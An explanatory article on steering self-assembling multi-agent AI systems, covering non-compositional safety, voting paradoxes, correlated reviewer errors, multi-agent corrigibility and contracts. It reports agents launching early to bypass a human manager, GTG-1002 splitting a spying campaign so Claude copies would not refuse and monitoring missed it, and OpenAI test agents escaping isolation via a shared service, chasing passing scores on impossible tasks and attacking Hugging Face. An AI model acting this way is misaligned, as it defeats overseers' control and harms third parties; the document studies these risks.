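# Steering AI Systems That Assemble Themselves from Interacting Components

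## What a self-assembling AI system is

A self-assembling AI system is a group of AI programs and tools that organize themselves while running, without a person fixing beforehand which of them work together or in what roles. As of late 2026, such systems are ordinary products. The coding assistants Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can each start more AI helpers in the middle of a job, and the programmer doesn't have to say whether one helper or a hundred should work on it.

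A *component* is any part that can combine with others, such as an AI model, an agent, a tool, a memory store or a monitor that watches for problems. An *agent* is an AI model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal. A *tool* is something an agent calls for a specific job, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task, starts or selects other agents and combines their results. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. The *arrangement* is the set of components active at a given time, with their roles, permissions and channels of communication. An *interaction graph* is a map of the arrangement, with components as points and messages, delegations or shared resources as links. An *emergent property* is a property of the whole that arises from interaction and that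 no component has alone, such as a traffic jam formed by many cars.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the template, a reusable design that exists before the system gets a task; the realized graph, the structure that a particular run uses; and the trace, the record of what happened in that run. The distinction matters to anyone who has to approve a self-assembling system, because the template and the realized graph can differ a great deal, whereas in a conventional pipeline they are largely the same.

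### Degrees of self-assembly

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies workflows as fixed, automated or evolving. Directories and markets of agents add a fourth possibility, in which there may be no single workflow.

In a fixed pipeline, an engineer decides the whole structure and can draw the interaction graph before the first run. For example, in ChatDev, an early system for writing software with several agents, each agent has a specialised role and the work passes through a set sequence of development stages.

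An orchestrator that starts subagents at its own discretion goes a step further. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one such run minute by minute. Kimi Code had forty minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences, from its documentation and a working copy that it could run. The main agent first wrote the shared code itself, then at 17.5 minutes divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 subagents, which all started within eleven seconds. Kimi Code's developers had supplied the means of launching a batch of subagents, but the model chose how many to launch and how to divide the work.

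The size of the group is hard to guess from the task. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects, Li and colleagues counted an average of 134 subagents per task for Claude Code and 67 for Kimi Code, while Codex's average peak never exceeded three in any group of tasks. Limits on size depend on settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a default cap of twenty subagents at once and three layers of nesting, but the cap of twenty does not apply in "ultracode" mode, which Li and colleagues switched on for their experiments.

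Further along the scale, agents rewrite their own workflow or tools. Claude Code's main agent already writes a script that schedules stages of subagents and specifies which must wait for which. In the design of *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every subagent has the same tools and powers as its parent, so one that meets a complicated item can write its own script and start helpers of its own. These scripts serve a single job. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, reserve the term "self-evolving" for changes that persist and that come from the system's own experience. They write an agent system as

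Π = (Γ, {ψ}, {C}, {W}),

where Γ is the architecture that connects the agents, and each agent has a model ψ, a context C (its instructions and memory) and a set of tools W. A self-evolving system takes the record of what it did, τ, and the feedback it received, r, and turns itself into a successor:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′.

A coding agent that writes itself a checking program after a failure and keeps it for the next task has changed W. If it adds a permanent reviewer to its team, it has changed Γ. Either change turns Π into Π′, which an overseer who approved Π has not approved.

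At the far end of the scale, peers find each other through a directory, a market or a shared store of files, and no orchestrator is necessary. Claude Code offers a modest version called "agent teams", in which agents message each other and share a task list. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) proposes a "Talent Market" that supplies agents on demand to an organisation made of agents. Real products span more than one of these steps, and a single system can move along the scale during a job, for instance when an orchestrator with a fixed set of agents gains access to an outside directory.

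### One report, two arrangements

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a small example. Agent A, an orchestrator, has to produce a financial analysis. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings. Agent C parses the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to compute trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The example assumes that none of the four agents could produce the analysis alone, so the ability to produce it is an emergent property of the system.

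Suppose an engineer has fixed all this and the agents pass their data directly to one another. The interaction graph then has four points and six links. A sends tasks to B, C and D and receives their results over three of the links. On the other three, B sends filings to C and news to D, and C sends figures to D. Only B accesses the open web, and only D runs code. Text from the web, which might contain planted instructions, can reach D without passing through A, either directly from B in the news or through C in the parsed filings. An overseer can therefore use the graph to decide where to put checks before the run.

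Now suppose A chooses its helpers from a directory at run time. It might start three copies of B. It might skip C and buy ready-made figures from another company's agent, or pick a parser that starts a subagent for each filing.

| Before the run | Engineer fixes the helpers | A chooses the helpers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of agents | Four | Unknown, and may differ between runs |
| Model and owner behind each agent | On record | Whatever A finds, possibly from another company |
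| Agents that can run code | D | Any helper that comes with that tool |
| Routes from the web to running code | Two that avoid A, both on the map | Any route that A or a helper creates |
| Author of each agent's instructions | The engineer for A, then A | A, then A's helpers for their own subagents |

A directory of 2,000 helpers offers about 1.33 billion sets of three, even before counting the ways to link them. The overseer can still decide what goes into the directory, how much A may spend and which permissions A may hand on, and can review what happened afterwards if someone kept the trace. But the overseer has to decide whether the run should go ahead before the realized graph exists.

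### Why assembly is cheap

Connecting programs used to take custom work for each pair, so connecting ten agents to fifty tools could take 500 custom connections. If all sixty programs follow one standard, each needs only one adapter, for a total of sixty.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the main standard for connecting agents to tools. Its current version, dated 28 July 2026, removes the opening handshake between the agent's software and the server that offers the tools. Each request now carries its own identification, and an optional discovery call returns a list of what a server can do, so an agent can use a tool once without opening or closing a session. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*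 (2026) reports a fourfold increase during the year. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, so the growth is more informative than the total. Tools are also easy to find through the project's public registry of tool servers, which opened in September 2025 and had close to two thousand entries by that November, according to Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025).

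Agent2Agent (A2A) is the corresponding standard for communication between agents. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks with no human in between. Google launched A2A in April 2025. The first stable version came out in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let a reader verify an agent's identity. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. It gives the example of Celia, the assistant on Huawei's devices, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside other apps. A signature verifies who issued a card, but not whether the agent can do what the card lists. *From Skills to Talent* attributes what it calls "hallucinated capabilities" to prose descriptions of roles.

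Copies of one model are even easier to organize. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) points out that a language model can switch from architect to analyst at no cost, whereas a company would have to hire or retrain someone. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies can exchange messages at very high bandwidth and that a coordinating agent can deal with each of them directly, which removes much of the need for layers of management.

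A group of agents that is easy to assemble can still be expensive to run. Li and colleagues gave 354 programming tasks to the three coding assistants, once with subagents available and once without. With subagents, the assistants used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors bill for) and were slower on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of assistant and benchmark. Ease of assembly is a better explanation for why these groups form than any general advantage in results.

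### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most work on AI safety has assumed that AGI would arrive as a single model, which its developer could test before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may instead appear first in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. They call this possibility *patchwork AGI*. Eric Drexler's earlier picture of AI services is a precedent for the idea.

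Tomašev and colleagues start from the uneven abilities of AI models. Models in 2025 could reason at doctoral level on some hard problems but blundered on easy ones, and most could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. If agents fail at different tasks, a network that routes each task to the right agent can do more than any single agent. Differences in tools and in the software around each model make agents more specialised. They also argue that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so demand favours many cheap specialists and systems that direct work among them. Standards such as MCP and A2A reduce the cost of connecting these components. The change could be gradual, or it could be abrupt if somebody adds a much better orchestrator to an existing network. They worry that people might not notice in either case, because there would be no single new model to evaluate.

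Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of one giant mind almost certainly wrong. They cite evidence that reasoning models improve by simulating debates among several perspectives. But this evidence also supports the opposing view, because a model that can hold the debate internally has less need of a network. *Position* (2026) also favours systems of agents over one scaled-up model. It appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no procedure is best at every conceivable task. But a team of agents is itself a procedure, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a team is better.

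The premise about short tasks no longer holds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's next large update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the result as tasks of about one human work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is more than ten times the 2025 figure, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its set of tasks. An agent of late 2026 with a search engine and a code interpreter could probably write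 the financial report by itself.

The assumption that models have uneven abilities has held up better. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another test it describes, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results raise a different problem for the hypothesis. A patchwork needs models with different weaknesses, but current models seem to share weak judgment, so adding more of them may not help. People could supply that judgment, and Tomašev and colleagues allow for networks that hire humans for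 narrow jobs.

The economic argument still mostly holds, because cheap specialists remain attractive even as frontier models get stronger. The experiments of Li and colleagues do not test this argument, since their subagents were not cheap specialists from a market, but they do suggest that groups help with larger programs. Averaged over the three assistants, subagents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 percentage points on the long-task benchmark with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on the one with the largest. The word "first" in the hypothesis is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2025, but the practical problem has grown because the parts of a self-assembled system are now agents that can each do a week's work.

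### Components, links and outcome

Someone trying to steer such a system can act on its components, the links between them, or the outcome. The end of the seqtk run shows how much these differ. After launching its 20 subagents, Kimi Code's main agent waited for all of them to return. It had assumed a two-hour limit for them, but the whole job had only forty minutes. Two reported back before the deadline cut off the other eighteen, five of which had already written their files, and the main agent never reached its planned assembly and final tests. The resulting program lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

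Steering the components would have meant giving each subagent a better model or better tools, which might have sped up the work but still left the main agent waiting for the slowest subagent. Steering the links would have meant delivering each result as soon as it was ready, as Codex does, so that the main agent could start assembling at minute 22. Steering the outcome would have meant rejecting any program that failed the tests. The tests would catch the missing commands however the components were arranged, but only after the forty minutes had passed, and they would not show that waiting was the problem.

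## Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

In the seqtk run, the program would have been incomplete even if all twenty subagents had written flawless code, because the fault lay in how the main agent waited for them. Safety can fail in the same way. A property is *compositional* if the whole must have it whenever every component has it. Some safety properties are compositional. For example, if no agent in a group has any connection to the internet, the group has none either. But *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) points out that good behaviour by the parts of a system does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, and the same goes for bad behaviour. An overseer needs to know which properties are compositional and what goes wrong with the ones that aren't.

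### Capabilities combine

Suppose a company runs two agents and wants to keep its customer records inside the company. The support agent can read the records but cannot send anything outside. The mail agent can send outside mail but cannot read the records. Neither agent can cause a leak alone, so both pass a check that examines each agent separately. But if the support agent can send text to the mail agent, the two together can leak every customer record.

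Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of case into a theorem. Write r for reading records, m for sending outside mail and f for the forbidden leak. The rule {r, m} → f means that r and m together make f possible. The *closure* of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that results from applying the rules again and again until nothing new appears:

cl({r}) = {r}

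cl({m}) = {m}

cl({r, m}) = {r, m, f}

The whole proof is that neither agent's closure includes f, but the closure of the two together does. Spera acknowledges that logicians have long known of such failures and that security specialists have studied them for decades, and presents the application to AI agents as new.

A security team might instead draw a map of one-to-one links, where an arrow from u to v means that anyone with u can get v. Every route on such a map starts from a single capability, and any member who holds that capability can follow the route alone. The map therefore can't show the leak, because whatever the group can reach, some member can already reach. The team could draw an arrow from r to f, but then every agent that reads records would count as a leak. If they leave the arrow out, they miss the pair. They could also add a point for "r and m together", which amounts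 to writing Spera's rule in another notation. In either notation, somebody has to think of the dangerous combination first, because the closure finds only the consequences, however distant, of rules that people wrote down.

The theorem also pools the capabilities of the two agents, which assumes that each can use what the other has. If the company cuts every channel between them, including shared folders, the leak is no longer possible. The theorem shows only that it isn't enough to check whether each agent can reach f by itself. Other rules about components can hold in every combination. For example, the company could let no agent send outside mail, though it would lose the use of outside mail. Spera's claim that no improvement in the design of components can repair the problem is therefore too strong.

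Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so every subset of a safe set is safe. If the pooled capabilities of an entire directory can't reach f, then no team from the directory can, and a single calculation covers all 1.33 billion teams of three in a directory of 2,000 helpers. Few useful directories would pass, since most would contain something that reads private data and something that sends messages. For the rest, an overseer can look for the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any member is removed, and check each new team against them. Testing whether a given set is one of these takes only one closure for the set and one for each version with a member removed, and Spera's own algorithm computes closures quickly. The test is therefore practical for large systems, although Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical. The main difficulty is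 the number of such sets, which can be very large. If a forbidden result takes twenty steps and two different tools can do each step, there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a case in which people deliberately exploited the gap between safe parts and a safe whole. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other copies of Claude. None of these copies knew the purpose, so they had little reason to refuse, and Anthropic's monitoring also missed the pattern. Combining agents doesn't always make them more capable, though. Anderson cites experiments by Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single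 agents that used the same number of tokens.

### Judgements combine

Groups of agents often settle a question by majority vote. Suppose three agents must decide whether to delete some old files, and the rule is to delete them if and only if the deletion is both authorised and harmless.

| | Authorised? | Harmless? | Go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
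| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's are consistent. If the system votes on the two premises and derives the decision from the results, it deletes the files, although two of its three agents would refuse. If it votes on the decision itself, it keeps the files but can't give a reason, because a majority rejects each possible ground for refusing.

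This is the *discursive dilemma*. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court of three judges whose votes follow the same pattern as the table. In the paper's more extreme example, three employees consider whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, which makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has two votes out of three, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the group decided by majority vote on each premise, it would make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

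List and Pettit prove that the problem affects every voting procedure that accepts any consistent opinions members may hold, gives all members equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. When a group has to judge two propositions and their conjunction, no such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements. Premise voting avoids this by dropping the last requirement, since it ignores how members vote on the conclusion. An overseer who asks each of the three agents whether it would delete the files will therefore get two refusals, even though the group will delete them.

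Some philosophers take this gap as a reason to treat certain groups as agents with views of their own. Under premise voting, the members' opinions about the deletion do not determine what the group does. If Agents 2 and 3 both doubted the authorisation, there would still be one vote for deletion and two against, but the group would keep the files. To predict what the group will do, one has to know its procedure and its judgements on the premises, and it can be simpler to speak of what the group itself accepts. In an interview in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), however, List says that a group agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd moving through a public space does not meet these conditions, even if it has emergent properties. By this standard, three agents that vote once and disband are not a group agent either.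 An orchestrator and its subagents come much closer if they keep a shared record of a project, work toward its goal for days and replace members that drop out.

Sceptics reply that the individuals still make every decision and can vote strategically. Agent 2 thinks the deletion is harmful. If it also votes no on "authorised", against its own opinion, that premise fails two to one and the files survive. Agent 2's aims explain this outcome better than any view held by the group. Treating the group as an agent helps predict what a stable system will do, but finding out which member is steering it requires examining the members individually. Neither description settles who is legally responsible for the group.

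The dilemma is not especially rare. If three agents answer both questions at random, with even odds, six of the 64 equally likely patterns of answers produce it, a rate of 9.4%. In a larger group it may be rarer or much more common. If each member independently accepts each premise with probability 0.6, a large group will almost certainly have a majority for each premise, but only about 36% of its members will accept both, so the dilemma is nearly certain. At 0.8, about 64% accept both and the dilemma almost never occurs. List's *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* gives the general conditions under which the probability of the dilemma approaches one or zero as the group grows.

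### Errors coincide

Voting can also make a group far more reliable than its members. List describes a study from the 1990s in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller graded a hypothetical student who gave the class's most common answer to each exam question. This student scored much higher than the class average. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If voters are right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three independent agents are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time.

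The weak point is the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose three agents review code for faults, and each misses 10% of them. A fault gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faults get through. If the agents are identical copies that always miss the same faults, the second and third catch nothing the first missed, and 10% get through.

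Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers use a simple model for this, originally for backup equipment such as pumps. Let p be the probability that one reviewer misses a fault, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a common cause, which affects all three reviewers at once. The probability that all three miss is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

The first term is the chance of a shared miss from a common cause, and the second is the chance that three separate misses coincide. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the result is 0.03 + 0.07³ = 0.0303, or about 3%, thirty times the figure for independent reviewers.

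| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All three reviewers miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% |
| 0.3 | 3.03% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a 1% share of common-cause failures doubles the overall failure rate. Adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. At β = 0.3, a fourth reviewer lowers the rate from 3.03% to 3.00%, and even a hundred could not bring it below 3%. Halving β would lower the rate to about 1.6%. Using a different model for one of the reviewers would achieve this if it removed half of the common causes.

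For agents, a common cause might be a shared model, a misleading passage in a file they all read, or an instruction from the same orchestrator. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this kind of failure. When something in its context leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies that encounter it are likely to do the same. Bad ideas can also spread through messages between agents. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family. This reduces the risk from a shared model, but a misleading file may still fool both the monitor and the agents.

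The formula doesn't supply β, and it leaves out causes that affect two reviewers but not the third. It can also mislead about what needs fixing, because errors coincide even among reviewers that have nothing in common if some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that reviewers miss 5% of easy faults and 55% of hard ones, and that one fault in ten is hard. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall. But all three miss about 1.7% of faults, seventeen times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent, although no reviewer has influenced another. An attacker would plant only hard faults, and would get about one in six past all three reviewers.

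### Corrigibility may not combine

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people with authority over it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives a well-known argument for how this could come about. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the true value and never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent defers because the human knows what they want and the agent is unsure.

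Humans do err, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how much error the argument can stand. In their model the human knows the true value u of the action but approves it with probability e^(u/t) / (e^(u/t) + 1). When t is close to zero the human almost never errs, and when t is very large the human might as well toss a coin. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

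|μ| ≤ σ² / 2t.

An agent defers to a human only when it is uncertain, and it defers less when the human is erratic. With σ = 1 and t = 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm's marketing manager oversees two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. Each agent can launch its campaign without consulting the manager, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and t = 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The table shows the value each agent expects from every combination of actions, with Agent 1's figure first.

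| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, Agent 2 is out of the game and Agent 1 prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. Agent 2 also prefers to wait when Agent 1 is out. Each agent is therefore corrigible by itself. But if both are waiting, Agent 1 does slightly better by launching, 0.41 to 0.39. Once Agent 1 launches, Agent 2 prefers to launch too, by 0.10 to 0.03. The only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, is that both launch. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

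This happens because waiting gives the manager an extra option, running only the other campaign. Each agent expects the other campaign to lose money and doesn't fully trust the manager to see it, so it launches first to rule that option out. Agrawal and colleagues give a test for this. If Agent 2 is going to launch anyway, Agent 1 only needs to consider the difference its own launch makes, z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 stays corrigible only if its belief about z passes the single-agent test. The variance of z is 0.32, which sets the limit on the mean at 0.16. The mean is 0.384, so Agent 1 fails.

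The example does not depend on the choice of 0.48, even though the agents are only just corrigible at that value. With everything else unchanged, each agent alone would wait at any expectation up to 0.5, but the test gives an equilibrium in which both launch at any expectation above 0.3.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group if the value of their actions together is the sum of the actions' separate values. With two agents, Agent 2's contribution is then the same whether Agent 1 waits or acts, so it cancels out when Agent 1 compares those options. The result can fail if the values don't add exactly. Suppose that two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when done together, and that an agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4. Alone, it would wait, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the expected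 contribution rises to 0.55, so it acts too. Agents in a self-assembled group work together because their actions are worth more in combination, so exactly additive values should be uncommon there.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to real agents. The two agents in the model choose at the same time and can't communicate. Each knows what the other believes, and a single human knows the true value of everything. Real agents exchange messages, which could help them agree to wait or to go ahead. The definition of a corrigible group is also strict, because a group with even one bad equilibrium fails it. In Agrawal and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, two nations' cyber-defence systems each get 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. Each does better by doing whatever the other does. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, so the pair counts as incorrigible,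 even though it would behave well if each system trusted the other to wait.

Much of the problem comes from human error. If the manager never erred, waiting would always be at least as good as launching, however the values combined. But the manager must choose among four options when two agents wait, and among 1,048,576 when twenty wait. A person facing that many combinations will not choose nearly as well as the ideal manager. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) analysed an earlier model of two agents and found a region where, contrary to expectation, one of them becomes more inclined to ask for supervision as the human becomes less rational.

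The single-agent argument also has problems. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how small changes to a related model produce agents that resist correction, and warns against assuming that formal results will transfer to real systems. That warning applies equally to proofs of incorrigibility. Another approach is to make deference a fixed priority, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a small set of separate goals, such as deferring to the human and keeping the off switch working, that take strict precedence over success at the task. It first proves that a single agent is corrigible in a one-round game, and considers agents created by that agent only when it moves to games of many steps. An agent built this way would not launch early to protect its campaign, because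 no gain for the campaign could justify bypassing the manager. If every member of a group waits no matter what the others do, the group waits. But a proof about an agent and the agents it creates does not cover unrelated agents that it finds in a directory, and developers would still have to train the priorities into a real model.

### What engineers can prove

Engineers routinely prove properties of a whole system by verifying its parts and reasoning about how they fit together. For some systems they have little choice, because testing the whole would take too long. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a typical requirement for safety-critical equipment as no more than about one failure in 10⁸ hours of operation. Confirming that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

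One way to do this is with *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract for a component has two clauses: what the component assumes about everything around it, and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. Contracts for the support and mail agents might look like this:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support agent | Nothing | Text it passes on contains no customer records |
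| Mail agent | Text it receives contains no customer records | Outside mail contains no customer records |

The support agent's guarantee satisfies the mail agent's assumption, so the pair guarantees that no record leaves by mail. A reviewer can verify this from the two contracts without examining every possible conversation between the agents. If a third agent joins and sends text to the mail agent, the proof holds only if that agent also guarantees clean text.

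Circular contracts need more care. Suppose that each of two agents promises to send clean text if the other does. If both leak from the start, neither has broken its promise, because neither promise ever applied. The usual fix is for each agent to promise that its next message will be clean if every message it has received so far was clean. Neither agent has received anything before the first messages, so those must be clean. The second messages must then be clean too, and so on.

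From this point of view, the failures above come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. The check on the mail agent assumed that nobody would give the agent records. The figure of 0.1% for three reviewers assumed independent errors. The test for individual corrigibility assumes that every other agent is off, which is false in any working group. Spera treats the non-compositionality theorem as a different kind of failure, because both agents in it do exactly what they should. But a contract for the mail agent would have had to state what it assumes about incoming text, which would have made the gap visible. Contracts can't list everything that a growing group might become able to do. As Spera notes, a contract proof covers one fixed arrangement and one property stated in advance.

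Contracts work best when the property is exact, the links are known and somebody can verify each guarantee. "This program never writes outside its own folder" meets all three conditions. "This agent never reveals customer information" is much harder to guarantee, because an agent can paraphrase a record, summarise it too closely, or follow instructions hidden in a document. Testing may show that the guarantee holds 99.9% of the time, but a contract proof requires it to hold every time. Claude Code averaged 134 subagents on the hard LoopsBench tasks. If each of 134 subagents independently meets its guarantee in 99.9% of runs, at least one will break it in about 12.5% of runs.

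Changing links cause a separate difficulty because the proof for the support and mail agents covers an arrangement that exists before the run, while a self-assembling system may add a helper during it. A2A's agent cards describe what a helper can do, but a list of skills is neither an assumption nor a guarantee. Sifakis similarly argues that MCP and A2A provide channels between agents without ensuring that what passes through them is reliable. Guarantees survive best when ordinary software enforces them from outside the agent. For example, if a mail server refuses every address that is not on a fixed list, that limit applies to any agent, including one that has just joined, though it doesn't prevent leaks to addresses on the list.

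### From possible to likely

Even if all of these proofs are correct, they do not establish how often the failures happen. We cannot estimate how many real teams are dangerous from an example with three capabilities and one rule, or from an equilibrium between two imaginary advertising agents.

The proofs show that a system can be unsafe even when every part has passed its check. They do not estimate how likely that is. Someone who approves a system because its parts passed is relying on a general rule, and a single counterexample refutes it. The system may still be safe, but the approval needs some other support, such as a test of the whole, a contract that covers the new arrangement, or a limit on what the parts can do together.

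There is limited evidence on how often safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools, from two public benchmarks, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). Joint requirements are therefore common, but these were ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules, and the figure doesn't show how often a joint step leads to something forbidden. Spera also used an automatic rule to find the joint steps in the first benchmark, and had not yet run the planned checks on two others. There is less evidence on corrigibility. Agrawal and colleagues report that the failure appears under many ways of combining values and call it the norm, but they mean the norm within their model, not among deployed agents.

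A rate across random teams would be the wrong number for many purposes, because nobody assembles teams at random. Suppose that one in a million of the 1.33 billion possible teams of three could do something forbidden. That is about 1,330 teams, but an overseer who tested a thousand random teams would have a 99.9% chance of finding none of them. An attacker needs only one and can search for it. An orchestrator also searches, without any bad intent, because it picks helpers that can do together what none of them could do alone.

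## The July 2026 case: how OpenAI's test agents organised themselves

The best documented case of unplanned self-assembly occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody designed the group, and it had no orchestrator until one of its members took on the job.

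Two accounts came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report that covers events from the first signs of trouble in the spring to the clean-up in late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July and on what the agents wrote and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

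### A broken test and a shared service

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program and names one vulnerability in it. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the named vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This figure can be lower because a model may reach the flag without using the named vulnerability.

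Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so a task among them was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion when they had a larger reasoning budget. Agents with a hopeless task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they all used an internal service for installing software packages, one of the few things they could reach. The service did not hide one user's activity from another, and agents had been leaving notes there since May. In one training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't open, guessed that another agent might have it, and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

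By early July the agents' traffic had brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the following afternoon the agents had found a different way to leave messages for one another.

The rebuild had closed some holes, but the tests still gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service. The main model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, so it may have kept the habit after the messages were gone. The agent that started the most important new board did not know of any earlier one. It saw traces of other agents in the service and came up with the idea of a board on its own.

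### How the group formed

That agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the bug it was supposed to exploit affected only data that the program then discarded. Late on 8 July it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A rival board that was about five hours older never became popular.

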